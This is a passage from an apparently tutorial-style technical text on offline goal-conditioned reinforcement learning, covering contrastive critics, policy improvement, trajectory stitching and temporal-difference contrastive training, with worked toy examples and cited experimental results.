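Recordings that a failure cuts short can mislead even when the demonstrator had no hidden knowledge. Contrastive training gives too much weight to the steps before a failure, multiplying their weight by 1/(1 − γ^L) when L steps remain. Because this factor is never less than one, Li and colleagues prove that the resulting critic never underestimates the value of an action for a goal and generally overestimates it.

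Suppose γ is 0.99 and a robot can lunge or walk. If it lunges, it reaches the goal in one step but falls over after ten steps. If it walks, it reaches the goal in 20 steps and stays there. The true values are 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 0.10 for lunging and 0.99¹⁹ = 0.83 for walking. Every state recorded after the lunge is the goal, so the scaled-up value of lunging is 1 and the robot chooses to lunge.

The remedy, Safe-CRL, uses what the paper calls the *survival mass*, Z, which is the probability that the robot is still running at the random later time that defines the future-state distribution. The true value is Z times the share of the surviving future that the robot spends at the goal. Contrastive training can recover only that share, which is 1 for lunging. Safe-CRL therefore trains a small extra network to predict Z, using only records of whether and when each run failed, and adds log Z to the score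 when it trains the policy. For lunging, Z is 0.10, so the correction restores the true value of 0.10.

Training needs a second correction when the same action sometimes leads to a quick failure and sometimes doesn't. Suppose half the runs after an action reach the goal at once and fail after ten steps, while the other half miss the goal and continue indefinitely. Uncorrected training puts the goal's share at 50%. But each failed run contributes only 0.10 of a full future, so the correct share is 0.10/1.10, or about 9%. Weighting each training example by 1 − γ^L gives the correct share.

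In the experiments, most of the improvement came from adding log Z. On a task where a simulated humanoid must walk to a goal without falling, the uncorrected method kept it at the goal for 14 of 1,000 steps on average. Weighting the examples raised this to 28, adding log Z alone to 289, and both together to 297. The humanoid learned to recover from near-falls. The corrected robots survived longer on average in all twelve tasks, but in five they reached the goal in a smaller share of episodes.

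All these robots could collect new data as they learned, so the tests don't show how much the correction helps with a fixed set of recordings. The corrected estimates also still depend on β, because both Z and the goal's share describe what happened under the policies that produced the data. If the recorded robots tended to fall after a certain step for reasons specific to them, the estimate for a steadier robot would still use their low survival mass for that step.

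## One step of policy improvement: what it gains and where it stops

An agent that learns from recordings can use the behavior values of the people in them to choose better actions than those people took on average. A classical theorem guarantees that the resulting policy is at least as good as theirs. In the two-road network, though, one round of improvement still doesn't find the best route.

### The improvement theorem

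Take any policy π and its values Q^π. The value of a state, V^π(s), is the average of Q^π(s, a) over the actions that π takes there. *Policy improvement* replaces π with a policy π′ whose actions have at least as high an average in every state:

Σ over a of π′(a | s) × Q^π(s, a) ≥ V^π(s).

The simplest candidate is the *greedy* policy, which always takes the action with the highest value. Any policy π′ that meets the condition is at least as good as π from every state. If the agent follows π′ for one step and π from then on, the condition guarantees that it does no worse than by following π throughout. If it follows π′ for two steps instead of one, only the second step changes, and the condition applies there too. Each further step of π′ keeps the value the same or raises it, and discounting makes the distant future negligible, so following π′ forever is also no worse than following π.

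The recorded travelers split evenly at A, so their behavior has a value of 0.5 × 0.18 + 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.495 there. The greedy policy takes the long road at A, which gives it a value of 0.81, and would finish if it were ever at B.

Evaluating this new policy gives "short" a value of 0.90, because the policy always finishes at B and so reaches G in two steps. A second greedy step therefore switches to the short road, and evaluating again leads to no further change.

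| Policy | Value of "short", then following the policy | Value of "long", then following the policy | Choice at A | Value at A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded behavior | 0.18 | 0.81 | half each | 0.495 |
| After one step | 0.90 | 0.81 | long | 0.81 |
| After two steps | 0.90 | 0.81 | short | 0.90 |

Alternating evaluation and improvement in this way is called *policy iteration*. With exact values and a finite number of states and actions, it ends at the best policy.

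*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) measures such gains with the *performance difference lemma*. An action's advantage is the amount by which its behavior value exceeds the average in that state, and the total gain is the discounted sum of the advantages of the actions the new policy takes. At A, "long" has an advantage of 0.81 − 0.495 = 0.315. C and E each have only one action, so its advantage is zero and the total gain is 0.315. The first step misses the larger advantage of "finish" at B, 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, because the new policy never goes to B.

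The second step is harder with offline data because it requires the value of a policy that didn't collect the data. One way to estimate that value is to keep only the travelers whose later moves match the new policy. On the short road, that leaves ten travelers, and their average is correct. But if a journey involves twenty choices between two actions and the recorded travelers chose at random, only about one record in a million matches. TD training can avoid this problem through *off-policy evaluation*, which estimates the values of a policy other than the one that collected the data.

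### The guarantee for contrastive learning

The 0.495 figure is easy to beat because it includes forty travelers who didn't want to go to G. Of the sixty who did, fifty took the long road and ten took the short one, so their average value at A was (50 × 0.81 + 10 × 0.90)/60 = 0.825. The greedy policy's value of 0.81 is slightly worse than the average for those sixty.

Lemma 4.2 in the contrastive learning paper by Eysenbach and colleagues makes this harder comparison. For each goal, it compares the new policy with the old policy under the command to reach that goal. The lemma assumes finite sets of states and actions, a perfect critic, and a filter on the training data. The filter looks at each recorded stretch that leads from a state-action pair to a later state g. It compares the probability of that stretch under the command the agent actually had with its probability under the command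 g, and discards the stretch if the ratio differs from 1 by more than ε. The conclusion is that, for every goal the agent may be given,

value of the new policy ≥ value of the old policy − 2γε/(1 − γ).

The error term comes from a standard result about choosing actions using value estimates that are off by up to ε. The critic may overrate the chosen action by ε and underrate a rejected one by ε, and these losses add up over later steps. The term is 18ε at γ = 0.9 and 198ε at γ = 0.99. Since no value exceeds 1, the bound at γ = 0.99 is uninformative unless ε is below about 0.005.

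The proof relies on the filter to keep the values under different commands within ε of each other, but in the two-road network the value of "short" for G is 0.90 under the command G and 0 under the command D. Every traveler reached the place they were bound for, so the two probabilities are equal for stretches that end at G or D, and the filter keeps all of these stretches however small ε is. D still follows "short" four times as often as G, and the critic still prefers the long road. With ε = 0.0005, the lemma allows a loss of at most 0.009, but the actual loss is 0.825 − 0.81 = 0.015. The guarantee can be trusted only if the values are within ε of each other, which the filter doesn't ensure.

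The filter is also hard to apply to recordings of people, because it requires their intended goals and the probabilities of their actions. Even for an agent's own runs, where both are available, Eysenbach and colleagues found that filtering could hurt performance, and they left it out of their main experiments.

### When one step is enough

One step of policy improvement finds the best policy whenever the behavior policy's values rank the right action first in every state, even if those values are far too low. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, tested how often this happens when the behavior policy chooses every action at random. They computed exact values for 155 deterministic environments, consisting of Atari games, levels from the Procgen game collection and small grid worlds. Acting greedily on the random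 policy's values was optimal in 104 of them. PPO, a popular learning algorithm, found an optimal policy in 80 of those 104 but in only 15 of the other 51.

When one step of policy improvement isn't enough, a short lookahead often is. The *effective horizon* is roughly the number of steps an algorithm must search exhaustively before it can use random play for the rest. In the two-road example, a random agent at B finishes half the time, so its value for "short" is 0.45, and the greedy choice at A is still "long". If the agent instead assumes the best action at B and uses the random policy's values only after that, the value of "short" rises to 0.90 and the agent correctly chooses it.

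In a follow-up, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) made the same environments stochastic by having the agent repeat its previous action a quarter of the time. Acting greedily on the random policy's values still achieved at least 95% of the best possible return in more than half of the environments, and many more needed only a few rounds of lookahead.

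These results show that poor behavior can yield good rankings, but they don't transfer directly to recordings of people. A random agent tries every action and has no destination. The travelers at B turn off 80% of the time because they are going somewhere else, which makes the values for G learned from their data more misleading than those learned from random behavior. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021), which also takes a single greedy step on behavior values, gives conditions under which that step is optimal and notes that it need not be in general.

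Further steps can also do harm when the values contain errors. *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2021) compared one improvement step with several, and with continual updates to both the values and the policy. All three methods used the same penalty for straying from the behavior policy. They were tested on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets, with scores scaled so that random behavior gets about 0 and an expert gets 100. On data from a moderately good policy for Hopper, a one-legged robot, one step scored 83.3, several steps 53.0 and continual updates 54.2. For Walker2d, a two-legged robot, the corresponding scores were 85.6, 75.9 and 75.4.

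A new policy visits states and actions with few records, so its values are harder to estimate. Reusing the same data adds to the problem. If the estimated value of a rarely tried action is too high, the next policy chooses that action, and the next evaluation passes the inflated value back to the states that lead there. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe the errors as a false reward that the policy gets better at collecting with each round. They show this in a grid world with one good state and many bad ones whose rewards are noisy. A few of the bad states look good by chance, and the policy after one step performs better than later ones.

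The order reversed on data from random behavior. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, one step scored 6.9, several steps 13.7 and continual updates 16.3. Random data cover many actions but contain few good continuations, so later steps can gain more and spread less error. Mixing in a surprisingly small share of data from the moderately good policy was enough to put one step ahead again. These tasks reward running, and each dataset serves a single task. One step may therefore look better on them than it would on data from people with many destinations, because what those people do next often serves a goal other than the one being evaluated.

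### Choosing the best action and imitating successes

Behavior values also enter methods that never compute them. One is *goal-conditioned cloning*, the GCBC of the windy-corridor tests, which imitates each recorded action as if a later state had been its goal. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, use Bayes' rule to show what a perfect imitator does:

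π(a | s, g) is proportional to β(a | s) × Q^β(s, a) for goal g.

For G, the product at A is 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.09 for "short" and 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.405 for "long", so the imitator takes the short road 18% of the time. At B it always finishes. Its value is 0.18 × 0.90 + 0.82 × 0.81 = 0.826, which is better than the greedy policy's 0.81. The imitator does better only because the values at A are in the wrong order and it follows them less strictly than the greedy policy does.

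When the actions are ranked correctly, this caution gives up improvement. Russo gives the example of two slot machines that pay out 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, with a player who uses each equally often. The better machine accounts for 50.5% of the winning plays, so a player who imitates those plays chooses it 50.5% of the time and raises the success rate by 0.005 percentage points. A greedy player always chooses the better machine and gains 0.5 percentage points, a hundred times as much.

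Russo proves that the relative gain at each state, measured with the old values, equals the variance of those values across the recorded actions divided by the square of their average. At A this is (0.315/0.495)² = 0.405, so imitation raises the average behavior value of the chosen action by 40.5%, from 0.495 to 0.695. The remaining increase to 0.826 comes from finishing at B. The gain is never negative, so exact imitation of successes can't make a single behavior policy worse, though it may barely change it.

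That protection disappears when the data come from an agent that had a different policy for each goal. Suppose an agent is assigned goal X or Y with equal probability and can go left or right. Going left leads to X with probability 0.6 and to Y otherwise, and going right reverses these probabilities. An agent that goes left for X and right for Y succeeds 60% of the time. Relabeling pools all its runs, half of which went left. Of the runs that ended at X, 60% went left, so the imitator goes left for X only 60% of the time and succeeds in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of attempts. A greedy agent with the same pooled values would always go left for X and still succeed 60% of the time.

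Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues separate this into an averaging step, which mixes the policies for all goals, and an improvement step, which reweights the mixture by Q^β. Only the improvement step is sure to help. They undo the averaging by dividing the imitated policy by the average one. On standard goal-reaching tasks, the median gain was only 3% because the data were nearly uniform. The gain rose to 149% when they skewed the distribution of actions and to 62% when they skewed the distribution of goals.

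### The 2022 maze results

In their paper on contrastive learning, Eysenbach and colleagues tested whether one greedy step of policy improvement on the behavior policy's values was competitive in offline reinforcement learning. They used the AntMaze datasets from D4RL, in which a simulated four-legged robot crosses mazes of three sizes. Their method combined five contrastive critics with a behavioral cloning term in the policy's training objective.

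One comparison was with IQL, a TD method without a contrastive critic. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) explains that IQL aims to estimate optimal values using only recorded actions, whereas one-step methods estimate only the behavior policy's values. In principle, IQL could therefore find routes that a single step of policy improvement misses. The scores are success rates in percent.

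| Dataset | Contrastive with cloning | IQL | Goal-conditioned cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| umaze | 79.8 | 87.5 | 65.4 |
| umaze-diverse | 77.6 | 62.2 | 60.9 |
| medium-play | 72.6 | 71.2 | 58.1 |
| medium-diverse | 71.5 | 70.0 | 67.3 |
| large-play | 48.6 | 39.6 | 32.4 |
| large-diverse | 54.1 | 47.5 | 36.9 |

These were strong results at the time for a method without TD learning, but they don't show that one step of policy improvement beats several. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that IQL did not relabel goals, while the contrastive method learned from every later state as a possible goal. Its lead over IQL could come from this extra training signal. They also took the IQL scores from earlier work, which had used an older version of the datasets.

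The comparison with cloning is more informative because both methods relabel goals and neither uses TD learning. The contrastive method led on all six datasets, by 16 points on large-play. Choosing actions by their behavior values therefore improved on imitation alone. Some of the lead came from using more critics, since the method scored 41.6 on large-play with two critics instead of five.

### The cloning term

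The cloning term gives the offline agent a second dependence on the data. The policy, or *actor*, maximizes a weighted sum,

(1 − λ) × f(s, a, g) + λ × log π(recorded action | s, g),

where a is the actor's own choice. With λ = 1 this is goal-conditioned cloning, and with λ = 0 the actor follows the critic alone. Without the term, the actor would seek out the highest scores, including the arbitrary ones of actions that nobody took.

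This restraint would remain even with a perfect critic, so correcting the values would hardly change the route. Replacing the behavior values at A with the optimal ones, 0.90 for "short" and 0.81 for "long", would raise the score of "short" by log(0.90/0.81) = 0.11. An actor trained only by cloning takes the short road 18% of the time. With equal weights on the two terms, the sum is largest when the actor takes it about 20% of the time, compared with 8% under the original critic.

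*Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a general version for continuous actions and a squared penalty on the distance from the recorded action. At the best action, the slope of the value is zero but the penalty still pulls toward the data, so the actor can't settle there unless the recorded action is the best one. In a test with two-dimensional actions, the best action was (0, 0) and the recorded ones were centered on (2, 2). Three forms of cloning all settled between those points. If the value is minus the squared distance from (0, 0) and has the same weight as the penalty, the compromise is (1, 1). Giving the value nine times the weight moves it to (0.2, 0.2).

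The remedy in that paper replaces some recorded actions with the actor's own earlier choices when those choices lie closer to the direction in which the critic's value rises. It raised the score of TD3+BC, a simple method with a cloning penalty, from 98.0 to 111.6 on one Hopper dataset. The remedy depends on the critic's value rising toward actions that are actually better. With a behavior critic at A, it would only make the actor more likely to take the long road.

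Another approach is to move away from the data in stages. Choi, Cho and Hong (2026), in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, train a chain of actors, with the first tied to the data and each later one tied to the actor before it. They prove by example that two such steps can reach policies that no single step of any size can. On nine D4RL tasks, four stages averaged 79.9 and TD3+BC averaged 41.9 when the total movement allowed was moderately large. When it was small, which is where TD3+BC works best, the averages were 69.1 and 66.6. A control that kept the later actors tied to the first one did about as well as the chain, so the benefit may not come from tying each actor to the one before it.

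These stages also differ from the second step in the two-road network, where the agent has to evaluate its new policy before it can learn that "short" is worth 0.90. If the critic keeps its values for the behavior policy, small steps move the agent toward the long road, however many it takes.

### What new data can correct

An agent that learns online can collect data with its new policy, then use that data to evaluate the policy. Eysenbach and colleagues describe contrastive learning on a fixed dataset as one approximate step of policy improvement, which can be repeated by collecting new data. Online agents can also omit the cloning term, as those of Bortkiewicz and colleagues do, because an agent that overrates an action will soon try it and find that it does worse than estimated.

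New trips may still take a long time to outweigh the old records. Of the fifty travelers who took the short road, ten reached G. If the agent adds n trips and reaches G every time, the share that reaches G is (10 + n)/(50 + n). "Short" overtakes "long" only when this share exceeds 0.9, which takes more than 350 trips. Since the agent prefers the long road, it makes those trips only when it explores.

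New data don't help if the agent's other goals keep producing the same mixture. Suppose the agent is sent to D as often as to G, and on every trip to D it takes the short road and turns off at B. If it tries the short road on 5% of its trips to G, then 1,000 trips give 500 records of "short" that end at D and 25 that end at G. The value of "short" for G falls to 0.9 × 25/525 ≈ 0.04, even though the agent always reaches G when sent there. A critic that ignores which goal the agent was sent to would keep ranking the long road higher. If the agent were sent only to G, the new trips would eventually correct the ranking.

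Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure*, tested whether agents could recover from a bad initial policy. Before training, they gave each agent ten updates that taught it to go right, whatever its goal. The agents then had to reach goals spread evenly over an open plane, learning from their own attempts. Contrastive learning and the paper's own method, which also learns from failures to reach the intended goal, both recovered and did almost as well as without the bias. Plain goal-conditioned cloning did not recover, because every trip to the right became a successful demonstration for some goal on the right.

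The randomness of the agents' choices helps explain the difference. In the methods that failed, it dropped to almost nothing immediately, so the agents produced no data that could contradict the habit. In the two that recovered, it first rose sharply, and the agents tried other directions before their choices became less random. An offline learner with the same initial data can become just as uncertain about where to go, but it can't try going left and learn from the result.

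## Stitching: what it means to combine recorded trajectories

An offline agent can't collect new trajectories, but it may be able to combine parts of recorded ones. If one recording runs from state P to M and another from M to G, there is a route from P to G even though no single recording follows it. Researchers call this *stitching*, but they use the word for at least three abilities, each of which affects a value estimate differently: joining recordings that pass through the same state, joining recordings that pass only through similar states, and choosing the best continuation where recordings meet.

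### Three small datasets

Two recordings share a state, M. The first goes from P to M and ends there. The second goes from M to G and stays at G. As before, actions always succeed and γ is 0.9. A Monte Carlo critic learns about P only from the first recording, where G never appears, so it gives P a value of 0 for reaching G. A TD estimate takes the recorded step from P and then uses its own estimate for M. The second recording gives M a value of 1, so P gets 0.9 × 1 = 0.90. Joining the recordings recovers the full optimal value, which is also 0.90, because M has only one way out.

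Now suppose the first recording ends at M₁ and the second begins at M₂, a hand's width away. If TD keeps a separate entry for every state, the entry for M₁ stays at its starting value, say 0, because no recording continues from M₁. The value of P then stays at 0 too. A neural network may give M₁ and M₂ nearly the same value because their descriptions are nearly the same, and P then gets about 0.90. That estimate is correct if M₁ lies on the same path as M₂, but the true value is 0 if a wall with no way around it separates them.

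Such mistakes happen in practice. *ASTRO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that methods which match states by straight-line distance can pick targets that lie behind obstacles and can't be reached in the steps allowed. ASTRO instead picks targets using a learned estimate of travel time. It then runs the connecting actions through a learned model of the environment and corrects them if they lead to the wrong place.

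The short road in the two-road network doesn't require stitching, because individual recordings already run from A through B to G. The Monte Carlo and TD estimates of 0.18 are below the optimal 0.90 only because they average over the exits at B.

Many datasets require both joining trajectories and choosing among actions. In the counterexample by Ghugare and colleagues, two collectors' routes cross at state 3. A Monte Carlo critic estimates the value of reaching state 4 from state 2 as 0, while TD estimates it as 0.45, half the optimal value of 0.90. The values in the table are for estimates with a separate entry for every state.

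| Recordings | What the agent needs | Monte Carlo | TD, averaged policy | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P to M; M to G | Joining at the same state | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| P to M₁; M₂ to G | Joining at similar states | 0 | 0 | 0.90, or 0 behind a wall |
| A to B to G (10); A to B to D (40) | Choosing the exit | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| 2 to 3 to 5; 1 to 3 to 4 | Joining and choosing | 0 | 0.45 | 0.90 |

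### A joined estimate is still an average

The 0.45 still averages over the exits from state 3, and the shortfall grows with the number of junctions. Suppose a route passes five junctions, and at each one half the recorded trajectories take the correct exit and the rest never reach the goal. TD can join the pieces correctly and still give the route only (1/2)⁵ = 1/32 of its optimal value. An agent that follows this estimate would choose a detour without junctions even if it were 32 steps longer.

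Lawson and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this point for a method called TD-Aug. It uses TD to train a model that generates future states of the averaged behavior policy, including states that no single collector reached from the same start. An imitation learner then treats those states as goals. If the model is exact and supplies all the goals, the result is still equivalent to one step of policy improvement on the averaged policy, with each action weighted by its value under that policy.

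The same generated states can replace some of a contrastive critic's positive examples. Across four mazes, this raised the agents' average success rate from 4% to 36%, while using states from a model trained by Monte Carlo gave 2%. Contrastive training itself therefore does not prevent joining, since the critic does much better when its positive examples include joined futures.

TD joins can also be inaccurate, because TD passes a value back one step at a time and errors can build up along a long route. *Transitive RL* (Park et al., 2026) reduces this buildup by combining short stretches into longer ones. In principle, the number of rounds of combining grows with the logarithm of the route's length rather than with the length itself.

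Choosing the best continuation takes something extra, such as the maximum over values that *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) builds into imitation methods. Ren, Hou and Song (2026), in *Needlework*, treat the two jobs separately when they edit recordings of robots. To join two recordings, one network proposes a short series of actions as a bridge, and another predicts whether those actions will reach the target and after how many steps. When both recordings end in success, the method keeps the bridge only if

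steps left in the first recording − (steps in the bridge + steps left in the second recording) > 0.

If the robot has 40 steps left, an 8-step bridge to a point with 20 steps left saves 12 steps. An 8-step bridge to a point with 35 steps left would be just as feasible but would add 3 steps. On a real robot, training on the edited data raised the success rate by 24 percentage points for folding sweaters and 18 for racking dishes, compared with the best alternative method for each task. All the recordings for a task had the same aim, so the number of steps left was a fair measure of how good a continuation was. In recordings of people heading to many different destinations, the most common continuations may not lead to a given goal.

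### Training on pairs that never occurred together

Ghugare and colleagues also find several meanings of stitching in the literature, but divide them differently. One is efficiency. If one traveler went from P to M and a hundred went from M to G or elsewhere, TD can use all hundred records to evaluate the action taken at P. Another is the ability to evaluate and improve policies that did not collect the data, which includes choosing a better exit. Their own work concerns connecting states that never occur in the same trajectory.

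Stitching can be treated as a problem of generalization. A goal-conditioned imitator trains on pairs of a state and a goal that one collector connected, but the average of the collectors' policies also connects pairs that no single collector connected. *Combinatorial generalization* is how well the imitator does on the averaged policy's pairs compared with the collectors' pairs.

A traveler could follow one collector throughout, switch collectors at every step, or switch only once or twice, at random times. Ghugare and colleagues prove that with each additional switch, every goal that was already reachable stays reachable, and more may become reachable.

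Their remedy replaces some of the goals in the training data. It first sorts all recorded states into groups of neighbors. Half the time, before the imitator trains on a state, an action and a goal, the method replaces the goal. It picks another state from the old goal's group, follows that state's trajectory forward, and takes a later state as the new goal. In the first small dataset, the step from P originally has M as its goal. The second recording also passes through M and later reaches G, so G can replace M as the goal, and the imitator learns to take that step when heading for G.

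The method can also connect M₁ to M₂ if they fall into the same group. The proof that it approximates a single switch assumes that neighboring states are about equally likely to follow any given action. A wall between neighboring states can break this assumption. The method also draws new goals from the recorded exits, so destinations that more travelers chose appear more often. It does not select the best continuation.

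The tests used newly recorded maze data in which each collector stayed in one region and the regions overlapped only slightly. The agents then had to travel between regions. Two imitation methods, RvS (a plain feedforward network) and the Decision Transformer (which also takes recent history as input), struggled with this. The new goals raised RvS's success in five of six mazes and on all four image-based tasks. Neither ten times as much data nor more layers helped the Decision Transformer much.

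The new data were necessary because most of the start-goal pairs in D4RL's maze tests already occur in its training data. The AntMaze scores from the 2022 comparison of contrastive learning with other methods are therefore weak evidence about whether these methods can stitch trajectories.

Even success on a start-goal pair absent from the data can have a cause other than stitching. In a network of five states, three of ten trained Decision Transformers reached a goal that no recording connected to the start. All three had learned to go up from the starting state whatever the goal was, which happened to be right. When the researchers changed the data so that the correct action there depended on the goal, all ten failed.

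### Why a Monte Carlo critic might be unable to stitch

The usual case against Monte Carlo critics needs five premises:

- The critic's positive examples all come from later in the same recording.
- Some starts and goals never occur in the same recording, however much data the collectors produce.
- For such a pair, the training loss favors the lowest possible score.
- The trained network reproduces the scores that the loss favors.
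- An agent with a wrong score at the start cannot reach the goal.

The premise about positive examples is true by definition. Adding generated futures, as TD-Aug does, makes it a different method.

In the new mazes, some pairs are guaranteed never to share a recording, but most D4RL test pairs do share one. An agent that learns online can also happen to travel the missing route between a pair, which is then recorded like any other.

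The premise about low scores follows from the formula for the best binary score. If g never follows a state-action pair, p^β(g | s, a) is zero, so the best score is the logarithm of zero, or minus infinity. Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning*, call the resulting bias pessimism. States from different trajectories appear together only as negatives, so training pushes their vectors apart.

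They also tested a method with neither TD nor negatives, which trains a network to predict the vector of a later state. As in contrastive training, the target is the mixture of the collectors' separate futures. When used to aid imitation, the method gave an average success rate of 35% over eight datasets, compared with 27% for a contrastive aid and 32% for a TD one. These averages show that TD is not always needed for good results on tasks that require joins. The experiment didn't test a contrastive critic that chooses actions by value, because the representations were only used to aid imitation.

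The weakest step in the argument is the move from ideal scores to a trained network. The ideal scores assume that each pair is fitted independently, but a network uses the same weights for every pair, so training on one changes the scores of others. If goals a few steps away usually get high scores, the network may learn a general rule about distance and apply it to a pair that no recording connects. Negative examples counteract this, but in a large state space a particular pair may never be sampled, even as a negative.

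The agent can also reach the goal despite a wrong score at the start. In the first small dataset, the critic assigns no chance of reaching G from P, but only one action is available at P. The agent takes it and arrives at M, where the critic's value is correct. Agents choose again after every step, so a Monte Carlo critic fails only if it ranks the actions wrongly in a state where the choice matters.

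By this argument, a critic that stores every combination separately will lack the joined value. Experiments are needed to determine how often trained networks produce it.

### Moving boxes

Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues ran such experiments with a puzzle in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (2025). They point out that an ant crawling on a sheet of paper often crosses its own path, while a fly in an empty room hardly ever does. Recordings of complex tasks, like the fly's path, seldom share an exact state, so even TD needs a network that generalizes between similar states.

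The study distinguishes three kinds of test. In *no stitching*, the training data contain complete journeys of the same kind as the test journey. In *exact stitching*, which corresponds to joining at the same state, one set of recordings leads from the start to a waypoint and another leads from that waypoint to the goal. In *generalized stitching*, which corresponds to joining at similar states, the recordings share no waypoint. None of the three categories covers choosing among several continuations.

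In the puzzle, an agent on a square grid must carry boxes to target positions. It can move in four directions, pick up a box or put one down. There are no walls, so it can't get stuck. The states are discrete, so the researchers can check whether a state has occurred before. Three boxes on a 4 × 4 grid can be arranged in 560 ways, and eight boxes on a 5 × 5 grid in more than a million.

| Setting | Task in training | Task in the test | Kind of join | States along the way |
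|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarters | Move all boxes to an adjacent quarter of the grid | Move all boxes to the diagonally opposite quarter | Exact | Often new |
| Few-to-Many | Some boxes start on their targets; move the rest | Move all boxes | Generalized | All familiar |

The last column refers to the paper's distinction between *open* and *closed* tests. In a closed test, the agent can complete the task without leaving the states that occurred in training. In an open test, it will probably reach new states, so it may fail because a state is unfamiliar rather than because it can't combine trajectories.

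The researchers compared three kinds of critic: DQN, which learns the value of a reward for placing all the boxes; C-learning, which trains a classifier of future states; and a contrastive critic. They built TD and Monte Carlo versions of DQN and C-learning, but only a Monte Carlo version of the contrastive critic. Each agent collected 500 million steps of its own experience and chose actions directly from the critic's scores, with some randomness.

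In Quarters on a 6 × 6 grid, the TD version of DQN was nearly perfect with one box, both in training and on the diagonal test. The contrastive critic and the Monte Carlo version of C-learning did much worse on the test than in training, even with one box. With more boxes, only DQN had an appreciable success rate on the test, and that rate fell to zero with four boxes. A safe solution moves all the boxes to an adjacent quarter and then to the goal quarter. The agents sometimes carried one box to the goal quarter too early, which left the boxes in an arrangement that had never occurred in training.

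Monte Carlo methods did far better in Few-to-Many on a 5 × 5 grid. The contrastive agent, trained on tasks that required moving only three boxes, still performed well when it had to move four. In the comparison with three boxes, one of which started on its target during training, every method except Monte Carlo DQN did nearly as well on the test as in training, and the TD version of DQN showed almost no drop. The researchers attribute Monte Carlo DQN's poor results mainly to weak exploration.

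Quarters combines exact joins with unfamiliar states, whereas Few-to-Many combines generalized joins with familiar ones, so these results don't mean that generalized joins are easier than exact ones. TD's failure with four boxes shows that TD is not enough when a joined route leads to unfamiliar states, but it doesn't show that TD fails to pass values through a shared waypoint.

A larger critic also raised test success in Few-to-Many and narrowed the gap between training and test, most of all for the contrastive critic, Monte Carlo DQN and the TD version of C-learning. The standard critic had two hidden layers of 256 units each, and the large one had two blocks of four layers with 1,024 units per layer. Using distances that obey the triangle inequality did not help, perhaps because every route in this puzzle is equally long in both directions.

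A larger network can fit individual pairs more closely, so by the argument from ideal scores it should stitch less. One possible explanation for the stitching is that the joined answer is also the simpler one. A critic that has learned how the value falls with the distance each box still has to travel can apply the same rule to three boxes after seeing only two move. *Is Temporal-Difference Learning the Only Path to Stitching in RL?*, the later conference version of the study, also raises the possibility that stitching gives a simpler model of the data. The 2025 version describes the difference between TD and Monte Carlo as much smaller than that between small and large networks, while the later abstract states only that TD's advantage narrows as networks grow.

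Bortkiewicz and colleagues acknowledge that their grid is simple, with few actions and sparse rewards, and that they compare only a few methods. They also did not train a separate policy network, and they leave the effects of exploration and data collection to future work.

Exploration could strongly affect the Monte Carlo results. The Few-to-Many setting controls which goals the agent receives in training, but the contrastive critic learns from every state the agent reaches. An exploring agent can pick up the box that started on its target and put it down elsewhere. If it also moves the other two, the critic trains on a complete trajectory in which all three boxes move. Some of the apparent stitching could then be ordinary learning from whole trajectories.

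A high success rate also doesn't show that the critic's values are optimal. An attempt succeeds if all the boxes end up on their targets, even if the agent took a long route, so an agent can succeed with values that are far too low. These agents also kept adding data from their improving policies, whereas the average continuation in a fixed set of recordings never changes. A network could join every journey in the two-road data perfectly and still value the short road at 0.18.

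## Temporal-difference contrastive training: estimating a policy that did not collect the data

The 0.18 for the short road averages over what the recorded travelers did at B. An agent trying to reach G needs the value of its own policy, which always finishes at G. A longer route may have no recording that follows the agent's policy from start to end. Temporal-difference training can still estimate the policy's value, because it uses only one recorded step at a time and can take the next action from the agent instead of the recording.

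### One recorded step and a prediction

The future-state distribution of any policy π obeys a recursion. With probability 1 − γ, the random later time is the very next step. Otherwise the agent continues from the next state, s′, where π picks an action a′. Hence

p^π(g | s, a) = (1 − γ) × P(s′ = g | s, a) + γ × [ average of p^π(g | s′, a′) ],

where the average is over the next states s′ and the actions a′ that π takes there. For "short" and the goal G, the first term is zero because the next state is B. If π finishes at B with probability x, the second term is 0.9x, which gives 0.18 for the recorded travelers and 0.90 for an agent that always finishes.

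The recordings have to supply only the result of each action. Any policy can supply a′, including one that never collected data.

### C-learning

Eysenbach and colleagues built this recursion into a classifier in *C-Learning*. The binary loss needs a real future state and a random one. By the recursion, the real state is s′ with probability 1 − γ and a draw from p^π(g | s′, a′) with probability γ. Nobody recorded any such draws, so the method uses *importance weighting*: it draws states from a distribution that it does have and counts each one more or less heavily to imitate the distribution it lacks. Here it draws random states from the data, and the weight of a state g is

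w = p^π(g | s′, a′) / p(g).

An ideal binary critic already supplies this ratio, as e^f(s′, a′, g). Each update therefore takes a recorded transition from s through a to s′, a random state g and an action a′ from π, and adjusts the critic to increase

(1 − γ) log σ(f(s, a, s′)) + γw log σ(f(s, a, g)) + log(1 − σ(f(s, a, g))).

The random state appears twice, as a positive example with weight γw and as a negative example with weight 1. If g can't be the next state, the optimal odds equal the average of γw. With p(G) = 0.3 as before, "finish" has a ratio of 1/0.3 = 3.33. If π always finishes at B, the odds of G after "short" are 0.9 × 3.33 = 3.0, higher than the 2.7 for "long". If a′ comes from the recordings instead of π, the weight is 3.33 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise, so the odds fall to 0.6, the same as for a Monte Carlo critic.

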